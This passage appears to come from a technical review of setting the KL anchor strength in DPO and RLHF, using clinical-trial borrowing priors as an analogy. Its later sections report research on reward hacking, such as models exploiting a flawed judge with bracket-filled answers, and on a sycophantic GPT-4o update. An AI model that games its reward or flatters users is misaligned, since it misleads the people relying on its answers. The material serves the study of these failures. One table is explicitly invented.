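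The main effect is on pairs that look like outliers. Suppose β is 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability, and the policy has moved 40 nats against a pair's label. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the pair's update has a weight of 0.098, close to the maximum. Under the mixture, the weight is 0.014, a seventh as much, because a rater with β = 0.02 could easily have made that choice. The mixture loss downweights improbable labels much sooner, which protects the policy from labeling errors but may also discard correct labels that are hard to learn.

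A prior on a0 also averages over an uncertain weight, but one unknown a0 applies to the entire old trial. MixDPO in effect draws a new β for every comparison, as if each old patient had a separate discount. In principle, thousands of draws can reveal a distribution, which a single pair of trials can't do. But the comparisons still can't determine the scale of β, because halving every β and doubling every shift leaves the loss unchanged while dividing the variance of β by four.

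Imai and colleagues use the learned variance of β to measure how much raters vary. The variance fell faster on HH than on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets built to capture diverse values. But the mean of β also ended lower on HH, so part of the difference may reflect larger shifts. The spread relative to the mean would be a better measure.

The table gives win rates against each model's supervised fine-tuned version.

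| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The lognormal version never did worse than DPO on this measure and added only 2% to the training time. The gamma version had the largest gains but also lost 11 and 17 points on HH. The choice of distribution matters more than a developer could predict, as the vague component did in the trial mixture.

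Khorasani and colleagues (September 2026) estimate a scale q for each prompt instead of a distribution. They use datasets in which raters recorded how strongly they preferred the winner, and convert that strength into a reward margin the policy should reach. Their main version subtracts the margin from β × shift and divides the result by q. A large q makes the loss less steep around the margin.

Known margins can determine the scale when choices alone cannot. Suppose raters compare responses A, B and C in all three pairings. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, the model can account for them by adding 2, 1 and 0 to the rewards for A, B and C, which leaves the scale undetermined. If all three margins are 1, no such additions exist, and the scale has only one possible value. However, the theorem takes the model's comparison scores as given, and most prompts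 in the researchers' training data have only one pair of responses. The researchers therefore train five pilot models, score each pair with the model that was not trained on its prompt, and fit a small network that predicts q from the prompt. They limit q to between 0.5 and 2.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version that also corrects for length won 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons with DPO on two sets of test prompts, and wrote shorter answers. That version combines strength margins, length correction and the learned scale, so the results don't show how much the scale contributed. Khorasani and colleagues caution that q may reflect unclear prompts or disagreement among raters, but is also affected by the pilots' own errors. Both their rule and MixDPO respond to the quality of the labels, but neither measures whether the quality of the reference justifies its weight.

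### Moving the reference

All the rules so far keep the reference frozen. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update it during training. In the hard version of their method, TR-DPO, the current policy replaces the reference every τ steps. In the soft version, the reference's parameters move part of the way towards the policy's after every step:

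new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variant that applies the soft formula only at intervals, using the open-source training library TRL.

Gorbatovski and colleagues start from the problem that DPO's loss flattens as the implicit reward gap, M, grows. Part of the loss's curvature is proportional to σ(M) × (1 − σ(M)), which is 0.25 when M is 0 and 0.02 when M is 4. During DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses often fall, and the lost probability goes to text that raters would not endorse and that is unlikely under the reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that a flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Resetting the reference to the current model returns every gap to zero and restores the curvature.

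It also removes the limit on how far the model can travel. Suppose each stage reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same. The first stage ends at π_ref · exp(r/β). That becomes the new reference, so the second ends at π_ref · exp(2r/β), and after K stages the policy is

π_K(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(K · r(x, y)/β)

The result after K stages is the optimum for a single run at strength β/K. For the prompt where the reference gives B a probability of 0.2 and B leads by one point, β = 1 raises B's probability to 0.40 after one stage, 0.65 after two, 0.83 after three and 0.9998 after ten. Each stage stays close to its own reference, but the anchor to the original model weakens toward zero as K grows.

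Resetting the reference while training on a fixed dataset amounts to counting the same patients repeatedly. Adding the same 40 new patients to the full old trial ten times gives Beta(231, 271), the same distribution that corresponded to ordinary fine-tuning at β = 0.1. If the patients were different each time, this would be sound Bayesian updating. Resets are therefore better justified when each stage uses fresh preference data, as in the multi-round training by Xiong and colleagues, although the newer pairs often come from the same raters or the same reward model.

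Real runs don't reach the optimum between resets, so K overstates the loosening. The soft version can loosen the anchor a lot despite its name. At α = 0.6, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by only two-thirds of a step, so the gaps stay near zero and every pair keeps close to its maximum weight. The learning rate and the number of steps then become the main limits on the total distance.

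Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that moving further from the original model is fine if quality improves. On HH with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 scored TR-DPO's answers higher than DPO's at the same large divergence from the original, and DPO's scores started to fall earlier. Lowering β alone didn't achieve this. The exact optimum for TR-DPO would have been identical to that of DPO with β/K, so the advantage has to come from the path that training takes. Results on the older Pythia models were uneven. With α = 0.6, the 6.9-billion-parameter TR-DPO model lost to DPO more often than it won on both dialogue and summarisation.

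The next table compares the rules on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues assembled the comparison from each method's own report.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | Not reported |
| TR-DPO, soft | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, hard | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

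Three rules for adapting the anchor each gain between 2 and 6 points on the length-corrected measure, though they change it for different reasons and two change it in opposite directions. These gains are therefore weak evidence for any one explanation of what should determine β. Each rule adds at least one setting to tune, and two can take the model further from its starting point than DPO does. In a separate test on HH, Lee and colleagues found that TR-DPO moved the model further than DPO or ε-DPO did and performed worse than ε-DPO at the same divergence. They attribute this to TR-DPO updating the reference on a schedule, without checking whether a particular pair needs it.

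The schedule alone determines when the reference is replaced, so a damaged reference would be replaced at the same step as a perfect one. Lambert notes that developers sometimes use an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint as the reference, and the same arithmetic applies if they do so repeatedly. They should measure divergence from the original model as well as from the latest reference.

### Using the reference's record on the pairs

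Clipping negative margins, as Yuan and colleagues do, is the only one of these rules that depends directly on how the reference ranked each pair. However, it relies on each label being correct. An adaptive rule closer to the trial methods would depend on the reference's performance across many pairs, measured before training starts.

The agreement check from the conflict section suggests a way to choose β, though nobody appears to have tested it. That check compared the observed agreement between the reference and the raters with the agreement that β implies. A developer could instead choose the β at which the two match. This avoids the problem with the training loss, because the reference's margins are fixed and so can't offset a change in β. The method resembles empirical Bayes for a0.

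For the margins that Yang and colleagues reported, with about 55% agreement, β is roughly 0.005. If agreement were 70% with margins of the same size, β would be 0.026. β could also be calculated separately for each topic, so that a reference that is reliable on arithmetic but poor on medical advice would have a different anchoring strength for each.

A β of 0.005 is not a safe recommendation, because one of the two 7-billion-parameter models in the sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan produced degenerate text at that strength. The calculation measures only how well the reference ranks pairs, but the anchor also has to keep the text fluent and the policy in the region where the reward is reliable. Response length also inflates the margins. Label noise still affects the result. Flipping a random 20% of the labels would reduce agreement from 70% to 62% and the fitted β from 0.026 to 0.014, even though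 the reference had not changed. Only repeated ratings of the same pairs can distinguish label noise from a reference that ranks pairs poorly, and none of the adaptive rules involves collecting them.

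## Testing the rule before the full training run

Statisticians get one attempt at a real trial, so they first test a borrowing rule on simulated ones. They choose the true response rates, simulate thousands of trials from them, apply the rule to each and count the mistakes. A developer can do something similar with small training runs, but each run takes far more compute than a simulated trial, and the developer has to decide what counts as a mistake.

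### Simulating trials with known answers

Statisticians call the results of these simulations operating characteristics. The main ones are the false positive rate (how often the rule declares a useless drug effective), power, bias and root mean squared error (a measure of typical error that combines bias with random scatter).

For the running example, a short calculation gives the same information as a simulation. The old result is still 30 responders out of 100, and the new trial has 40 control patients and 40 patients on a drug that does nothing. The trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug beats the control exceeds 0.975. Each cell shows the root mean squared error of the estimated control rate, in percentage points, and the approximate false positive rate.

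| True control rate today | No borrowing | a0 = 0.1 | a0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 points, 2% | 5.6 points, 2% | 2.1 points, 2% |
| 40% | 7.4 points, 2% | 6.2 points, 3% | 7.2 points, 12% |
| 50% | 7.5 points, 2% | 7.2 points, 5% | 14.3 points, about 35% |

Full borrowing works very well when the old and new rates match. With a gap of 20 points, it nearly doubles the error and makes a useless drug look effective about a third of the time. An exponent of 0.1 gives up most of the possible gain, but in every row it produces a smaller error than no borrowing. If the old rate had been higher than today's, the bias would have hidden real drug effects instead.

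Published simulations with matching controls also show gains. In *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, raising the exponent from 0 to 1 lowered false positives from 10% to 8.7% in one scenario. Power rose only from 20.8% to 23.3% for a small treatment effect, and from 35.9% to 44.8% for a larger one.

The result of such a test depends on whether the old data vary between simulated trials. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* distinguishes a conditional simulation, which keeps the old dataset fixed, from an unconditional one, which regenerates it for each simulated trial. The unconditional version shows how a borrowing policy performs over many trials. A sponsor with one old trial also needs the conditional version, because any chance error in that trial's data is already fixed.

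### The limit on power gains

Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues proved that, for many standard tests, borrowing cannot increase power if the false positive rate must stay at its usual limit. Once the old data are fixed, any borrowing rule is a rule about which new results count as success. For these tests, statisticians already know the most powerful rule at each false positive rate, and it uses only the new data. A borrowing rule with the same false positive rate can at best match its power, even if it borrows less when the old and new data conflict.

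Their example is a trial in 40 children that tests whether the response rate to a cancer drug is above 20%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded to the drug. The trial in children succeeds if the posterior probability that the rate is above 20% exceeds 0.95. The power figures below come from the binomial distribution with a true response rate of 30%.

| Method | Responders needed | False positives | Power | Threshold that restores control |
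|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% | 0.95 |
| Fixed exponent of 0.5 | 12 | 8.8% | 56% | 0.97 |
| Mixture prior, weight 0.5 | 11 | 16.1% | 69% | 0.98 |
| Empirical Bayes | 11 | 16.1% | 69% | 0.99 |

The stricter threshold in the last column brings false positives back below 5%, but it requires 13 responders in every row, so the borrowing rule becomes the ordinary test and loses its extra power. Psioda and Ibrahim had earlier proved this result for a fixed exponent and normal data. Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues quote their statement that, under strict control, "all prior information must be disregarded in the analysis."

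For a fair comparison, Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, measure the false positive rate with borrowing, then loosen the test without borrowing until its rate is the same. In the children's trial, a test that ignores the adult data and requires 11 responders has exactly the same power as empirical Bayes. The apparent gain of 27 percentage points therefore comes entirely from accepting weaker results.

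The proof has limits. Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues note that power can rise under strict control if the old data are also random and come from the same distribution as the new, as in an unconditional simulation. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) describes another exception, for trials that test one drug in several diseases. No single statistical test is the most powerful for every pattern of effects across the diseases, so borrowing between them can raise power for the patterns that matter most to the investigators.

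### When strict control is the wrong standard

Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues still support borrowing old information. They argue that investigators should give up strict control of the false positive rate when they have good reason to trust that information. The false positive rate only applies if the drug doesn't work, and good evidence from adults may make that unlikely.

Suppose the true rate in children is either 20% or 30%, and the adult evidence makes 30% four times as likely as 20%. Requiring 13 responders leads to the wrong decision 47% of the time, mostly by missing a useful drug. Requiring 11 lowers this to 28%. If 20% is instead four times as likely as 30%, requiring 13 is better, with 15% wrong decisions compared with 19%. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which a regulator may not accept.

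*Bayesian methods* describes a similar choice for the sepsis trial TIGRIS. It acknowledges that using a favourable earlier trial, EUPHRATES, in the prior will raise the false positive rate above the usual level, but rejects a stricter threshold because it would cancel the gain in power.

A trial design can give up strict control of false positives and still limit them. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that ties the extra false positives allowed to the conflict between the old and new data.

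### What the FDA asks for

The FDA accepts both positions in its draft guidance of January 2026. A sponsor can set the success threshold to keep false positives at the usual 2.5%, which suits trials that don't borrow. For most trials that do, the FDA describes agreeing with the sponsor to judge the design by its expected performance under a prior, such as the share of positive results that would be correct. The FDA also advises against using the false positive rate to measure how much a trial borrows, partly because that rate is calculated assuming no effect, while the prior assumes there is one.

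*Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, published in November 2026, still calls the guidance a draft, so it appears not to be final. The guidance's recommendations are detailed but not binding.

Sponsors should specify in advance the prior and the process for choosing its sources. They should include evidence that counts against the drug and explain why they left out any source. *Selection Bias* gives the example of three old trials with control response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Dropping the third lowers the average from 20% to 17.5%, which makes a new drug look better. The sponsor may have a good reason to drop it, such as its age, but the choice is suspect if the sponsor already knew the result.

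Sponsors also have to show that the old data are relevant. The FDA lists factors to consider, including the age of the data and differences in patients, outcomes, measurement and standard of care. If doubts remain, sponsors should discount the old data. In a children's trial, for example, undiscounted adult data might be enough to meet the success criterion regardless of the children's results. The agency accepts power priors but warns that a fixed exponent may perform worse than methods that adjust when the old and new data conflict.

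The sponsor should report the prior's effective sample size across the plausible range of results, since a dynamic method borrows different amounts depending on the results. Simulations should cover plausible degrees of conflict, including no effect in the new population. The sponsor can generate the simulated truths from a different prior than the one used in the analysis, to see what happens when the analysis prior is wrong. After the trial, the sponsor should report a conflict check and repeat the analysis with different amounts of borrowing.

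*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports the statistician Frank Harrell's objection that tying Bayesian decisions to false positive limits creates confusion. Harrell nevertheless welcomes the FDA's draft guidance in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), because it is the agency's first to include purely Bayesian measures of performance.

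### Planting known conflicts in preference data

No published work appears to test β in this way, so the design here is an inference from trial practice. The developer first writes down a measure of success and limits on harm, because a developer who sets these after seeing the results can justify almost any β. The measure of success could be the share of prompts on which human raters prefer the tuned model's answer to the reference's. A harm limit could be the largest acceptable drop in score on a maths test.

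The developer then needs cases with known answers. Pairs on which five raters agree are a reasonable start, and the developer can plant two kinds of conflict in them:

- **Wrong labels.** Reverse every label on a few topics. Reversing labels at random across the whole dataset would mostly weaken the learned preferences, whereas a consistent reversal teaches the model something false. The share of these errors that the tuned model adopts is the counterpart of the false positive rate.
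- **A wrong reference.** Train the reference on rejected responses for some other topics, as Yang and colleagues did, and leave the labels correct. The share of these faults that preference training corrects is the counterpart of power.

Suppose two prompts have the same reference margin and the same learned reward gap, but the label is right for one and wrong for the other. At the optimum, any β low enough to correct the reference on the first prompt also overturns its correct preference on the second. Changing β therefore trades corrections against errors. To get more corrections and fewer errors, the developer needs information that distinguishes the two prompts, such as repeated ratings.

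This also suggests a fairer way to test adaptive rules. Papers that propose them usually compare them with DPO at only one or a few values of β, but a rule that loosens the anchor may do no better than DPO with a smaller β. The developer should retune the fixed β until DPO adopts the same share of planted errors as the adaptive rule, then compare the corrections each adopts. Jesse, Uschner and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data*, warn that researchers who propose a borrowing method tend to report over-optimistic simulations of it. They recommend comparisons by people with no method to promote.

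Each small run should start from the same frozen reference, with a new random seed and a new sample of pairs. The score should come from people or from a stronger judge model that wasn't used to label the training data. Alternatively, a large reward model can replace the raters, as Gao and colleagues did, so that the true score is available for every answer.

Plotting quality against KL divergence is more informative than plotting it against β, since runs at the same β can end at different distances from the reference. If quality peaks at about 15 nats in every run, the developer can use that distance as a target in the full run, though the peak may move with model size. Liu, Liu and Cohan found different best values of β for two models of the same size, so tests on a small model can narrow the range but can't determine the final value.

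### Many strengths from one trained model

A sweep over β normally needs a training run for each value. Liu and colleagues avoid most of these runs with decoding-time realignment, which combines the reference with one model tuned at β to approximate a model tuned at β/λ. At each token, the method multiplies the tuned model's scores for the possible next tokens by λ and the reference's scores by (1 − λ), adds them, and converts the sums to probabilities.

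Their main test used summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a T5-Large model by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1, used mixtures to imitate anchor strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and had the language model PaLM 2 compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures indicated that an anchor weaker than 0.1 would do better, and models retrained at those strengths confirmed it. But when they trained with DPO at the same β on the same task, the sweep indicated that a stronger anchor would do better, so the best nominal β differed between the two training methods.

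Another experiment used a reward with a known flaw, which penalised any summary outside 40 to 50 tokens and ignored the content. As λ rose, the mixtures scored higher on this reward, at about the same rate as retrained models, but PaLM 2 rated their summaries worse. A developer who measured only the reward would have chosen the weakest anchor.

Liu and colleagues also tested Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Its MT-Bench score was near its peak at that strength and barely lower at an imitated β of 0.2. To check this, they retrained the model at 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10, against 7.37 for the original, but it kept more of its maths ability and had a higher average on a group of standard benchmarks. A stronger anchor can therefore be the better choice when quality barely changes with β.

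The approximation is least reliable when λ exceeds 1, meaning the anchor is weaker than the one used in training. In the summary experiment, Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. The mixtures' results were close to those of the retrained models at small λ, but the difference increased as λ grew.

For example, suppose an answer starts with token A or B, each with probability 0.5 under the reference. Two equally likely answers start with A, with rewards of 2.2 and 0, and one starts with B, with a reward of 1.61. At β = 1, the two A answers have the same total weight as the B answer, so the tuned model also gives A a probability of 0.5. Mixing the two models token by token therefore keeps A at 0.5 for every λ. But the true optimum gives A a higher probability as the anchor weakens, because a weaker anchor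 favours the answer with a reward of 2.2 more.

| λ | Strength imitated | True probability of A | Token-by-token mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

It is therefore safer to train one model near the weak end of the range and imitate the stronger values, as long as that model still writes fluently. The method also can't reproduce how a different β would have changed training, so the developer should retrain at the most promising strengths. Running two models doubles the time and memory of generating text. Averaging the models' parameters avoids this, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the mixture.

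### A small plan with invented numbers

The results in this example are invented. A developer plans to test five anchoring strengths on a small model, with wrong labels planted on 0%, 10% or 30% of topics. An earlier audit suggests that the real data have systematic errors on about 10% of topics. The developer trains each combination with three random seeds. People compare each tuned model with the reference on 1,000 ordinary prompts, and another 200 prompts test the planted errors.

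The developer writes down the decision rule before training:

1. Rule out any strength at which the model may adopt more than 25% of the planted errors, using the upper end of the 95% interval at the worst level of conflict.
2. Of the remaining strengths, choose the one with the highest win rate at 10% conflict.
3. If a stronger anchor comes within 2 percentage points of that win rate, choose it instead.

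| β | KL divergence, nats | Win rate, no conflict | Win rate, 10% conflict | Win rate, 30% conflict | Errors adopted, 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 62% | 55% | 41% | 70% |
| 0.03 | 31 | 66% | 62% | 48% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 63% | 61% | 54% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 57% | 56% | 53% | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 52% | 52% | 51% | 3% |

The first step removes 0.01 and 0.03. With 200 prompts, the interval around 18% reaches about 23%, so 0.1 passes and the second step selects it. Compared with 0.03, this choice loses 3 percentage points if the labels are clean and gains 6 if they are wrong on 30% of topics. A harm limit of 20% would have led to 0.3, so the developer has to set the limit first. The interval leaves out differences between seeds, so more runs are worthwhile when a result is this close to the limit.

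The full plan takes 45 small runs. With decoding-time realignment, the developer could train only at a strength of 0.01, which takes nine runs, and approximate the other strengths. Retraining at 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 with 10% conflict would add nine more runs. The developer would then try 0.1 and a neighbouring value in short runs of the full-size model.

The final record should include:

- the reference checkpoint, the preference data and the method of planting conflicts;
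- the success measure, harm limits and decision rule, with the date of writing and any later changes;
- the β, seed, number of steps and KL divergence of every run, including failed ones, with the direction of the divergence and the prompts behind it;
- win rates and harm results for all five strengths, with intervals, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on β;
- the identity of any judge model and how often it agreed with people on a shared sample;
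- which results came from retrained models and which from mixtures.

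## When the anchor is too weak

A developer who sets β too low can end up with a model worse than the reference, because a weak anchor lets training move the policy towards whichever responses the reward model overrates. In the trial example, by contrast, a statistician who sets a0 too low loses some precision but still gets a sound estimate from the new patients.

### How the score separates from quality

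A reward model learns from responses that the reference or a similar model wrote. Suppose raters compared 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 responses, and the reference writes a certain kind of bad answer once in a million tries. The raters probably never saw one. If the reward model happens to score such an answer 2 points above everything else, nothing in the data corrects the mistake, even if the scores for all 200,000 rated responses are right.

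The optimal policy multiplies this answer's probability by exp(2/β) relative to the others.

| β | Multiplier | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Every row uses the same reward model. At β = 0.1, the policy is 13.8 nats from the reference and almost always writes the answer that nobody checked.

Rated responses can mislead a reward model too. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that it encouraged a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. Preference data can produce this behaviour if they reward support and confidence more than accuracy.

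### The gold-reward experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Human ratings of so many policies would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then trained the policy against one of these smaller models. The gold model could score the policy's answers at any point in training.

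The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score, measured from the reference's own score:

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (u − v · log d)

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (u − v · d)

The constants u and v depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues fitted the second curve to data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results at about 10 nats.

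The first curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at log d = u/v − 1. The rest of the curve then follows for any values of the constants.

| Divergence relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

A developer who misses the best distance by a factor of two loses little in either direction. With larger errors, going too far is worse than stopping short. If quality peaks at 20 nats, the curve implies that the entire gain is lost at about 148 nats.

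Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in the true score. If the learned score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high learned score would still raise the true score, though by less than the learned score. If the true score and the noise had equal variances, the true score would rise half as much. For the true score to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by being largest on unusual responses.

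Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised only the learned score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect on quality as stopping early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Lambert instead says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence.

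### How much distance the data support

More preference data should let a policy safely move further from its reference. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how much further. It treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, there are two limits on the possible gain.

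A policy at divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The other limit comes from the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. The best of 2M normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log 2M). The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

Beyond about log M nats, more divergence gives the policy more room to exploit errors but no more true reward to find. (The full formula counts only the comparisons relevant to a given prompt.)

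The useful distance from the reference grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Log M is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000, so collecting 500 times as much data only doubles the useful distance and raises the possible gain by 40%. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed, the optimal policy's divergence is proportional to 1/β², so a developer who started with β at 0.1 would lower it only to about 0.07 to double the divergence.

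Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller learned reward models. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against growth as fast as √M or M than it is for √log M over log M. It also selected or reweighted responses that the reference had already written. Reinforcement learning uses much more divergence for the same gain, so log M is not a suitable target for a training run.

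### The same decline in DPO

DPO trains no separate reward model, but output quality still rises and then falls as the anchor weakens. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven anchoring strengths, and calculated win rates from GPT-4's judgments of the summaries. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to their reinforcement-learning runs also fitted these win rates.

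With weak anchors, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest models drifted furthest and declined almost immediately. Neither the training loss nor the share of correctly ranked pairs predicted the win rate among models of the same size, so a developer who watches only those numbers would miss the decline.

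When the preferences in the data are unanimous, as they are for any pair with a single label, DPO has no finite optimum, so a positive β doesn't prevent this drift. At β = 0.1, the optimal shift towards the preferred response is 22 nats when 90% of labels agree and 69 nats when 99.9% agree, but when all of them agree, the loss keeps falling as the model moves further. A larger β slows the drift but doesn't limit it, so how far the model moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

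*Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes the consequence as overfitting regardless of the KL term. A separate reward model also has no finite best score for a pair with unanimous preferences, but its training ends with finite scores. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves from the reference to increase them.

IPO replaces the DPO loss with one that has a finite target:

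Loss = (shift − 1/(2β))²

IPO's target comes from rewarding each response with its chance of being preferred, which can't exceed 1. Suppose everyone prefers the same response in a pair, and each response is compared with one drawn at random from that pair, with a comparison against itself counting as half a win. The preferred response then wins 75% of the time and the other wins 25%. Dividing the gap of 0.5 by β gives a target of 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small synthetic experiment in which IPO avoided DPO's overfitting. In the summarisation runs, IPO also reached lower divergences and declined less than DPO.

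Neither loss controls the probabilities of responses outside the pair. Suppose the reference gives responses A and B a probability of 0.45 each and response C 0.10, and raters compare only A and B.

| Policy | A | B | C | Shift towards A | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.2 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.2 nats | 1.79 nats |

The two policies have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss, although the second almost always gives an answer that nobody rated. An explicit KL penalty would favour the first. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the training data.

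### Penalties, resets and gradient regularisation

If a KL penalty only had the effect of early stopping, a developer could drop it and stop training by hand. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training without a penalty to three forms of restraint: an ordinary KL penalty, a KL penalty whose reference was reset to the current policy at intervals, and gradient regularisation, which doesn't use a reference.

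Gradient regularisation penalises the model in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes with the model's parameters. This favours broad peaks in the reward over sharp ones. Ackermann and colleagues argue that undeserved scores often occur at sharp peaks. For example, odd formatting might raise a wrong answer's score, but a slight change to the format would remove the advantage.

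Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and measured how often a judge model preferred the models' answers to a set of existing ones. They ran each method at the best anchoring strength found in a search and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
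| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Without a penalty, the two smaller models gained almost nothing. The penalty added 4 to 9 points even though the unpenalised runs also stopped early, so here it did more than shorten training. This is evidence that Gao and colleagues' result is not a general rule.

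The next experiment used the GSM8K maths problems with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the final answer and its format. The other came from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model, which had the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5.

| Training | Program, 0.5 billion | Program, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
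| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The danger of a weak anchor depends on how easily the policy can get reward for bad answers. When the judge scored the answers and there was no KL penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Ackermann and colleagues found that unregularised training produced answers full of brackets and invented tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. When the program checked the answers, leaving out the penalty did no harm, and including it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. Consistent with this result, some developers now omit the penalty when they use such a program.

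Resets worked better when the models learned to summarise Reddit posts. They raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B. For Qwen 2.5, the win rate rose from 54.1% to 70.2% at 0.5 billion parameters but fell from 82.5% to 82.0% at 1.5 billion. With Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets.

Gradient regularisation therefore looks like a real alternative to the KL penalty for protecting against a flawed reward, at least in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Its theory assumes continuous actions instead of text, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could lead a model to a broad peak that is still wrong. It also has no term to protect abilities that the training prompts don't use.

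### Errors that no β can contain

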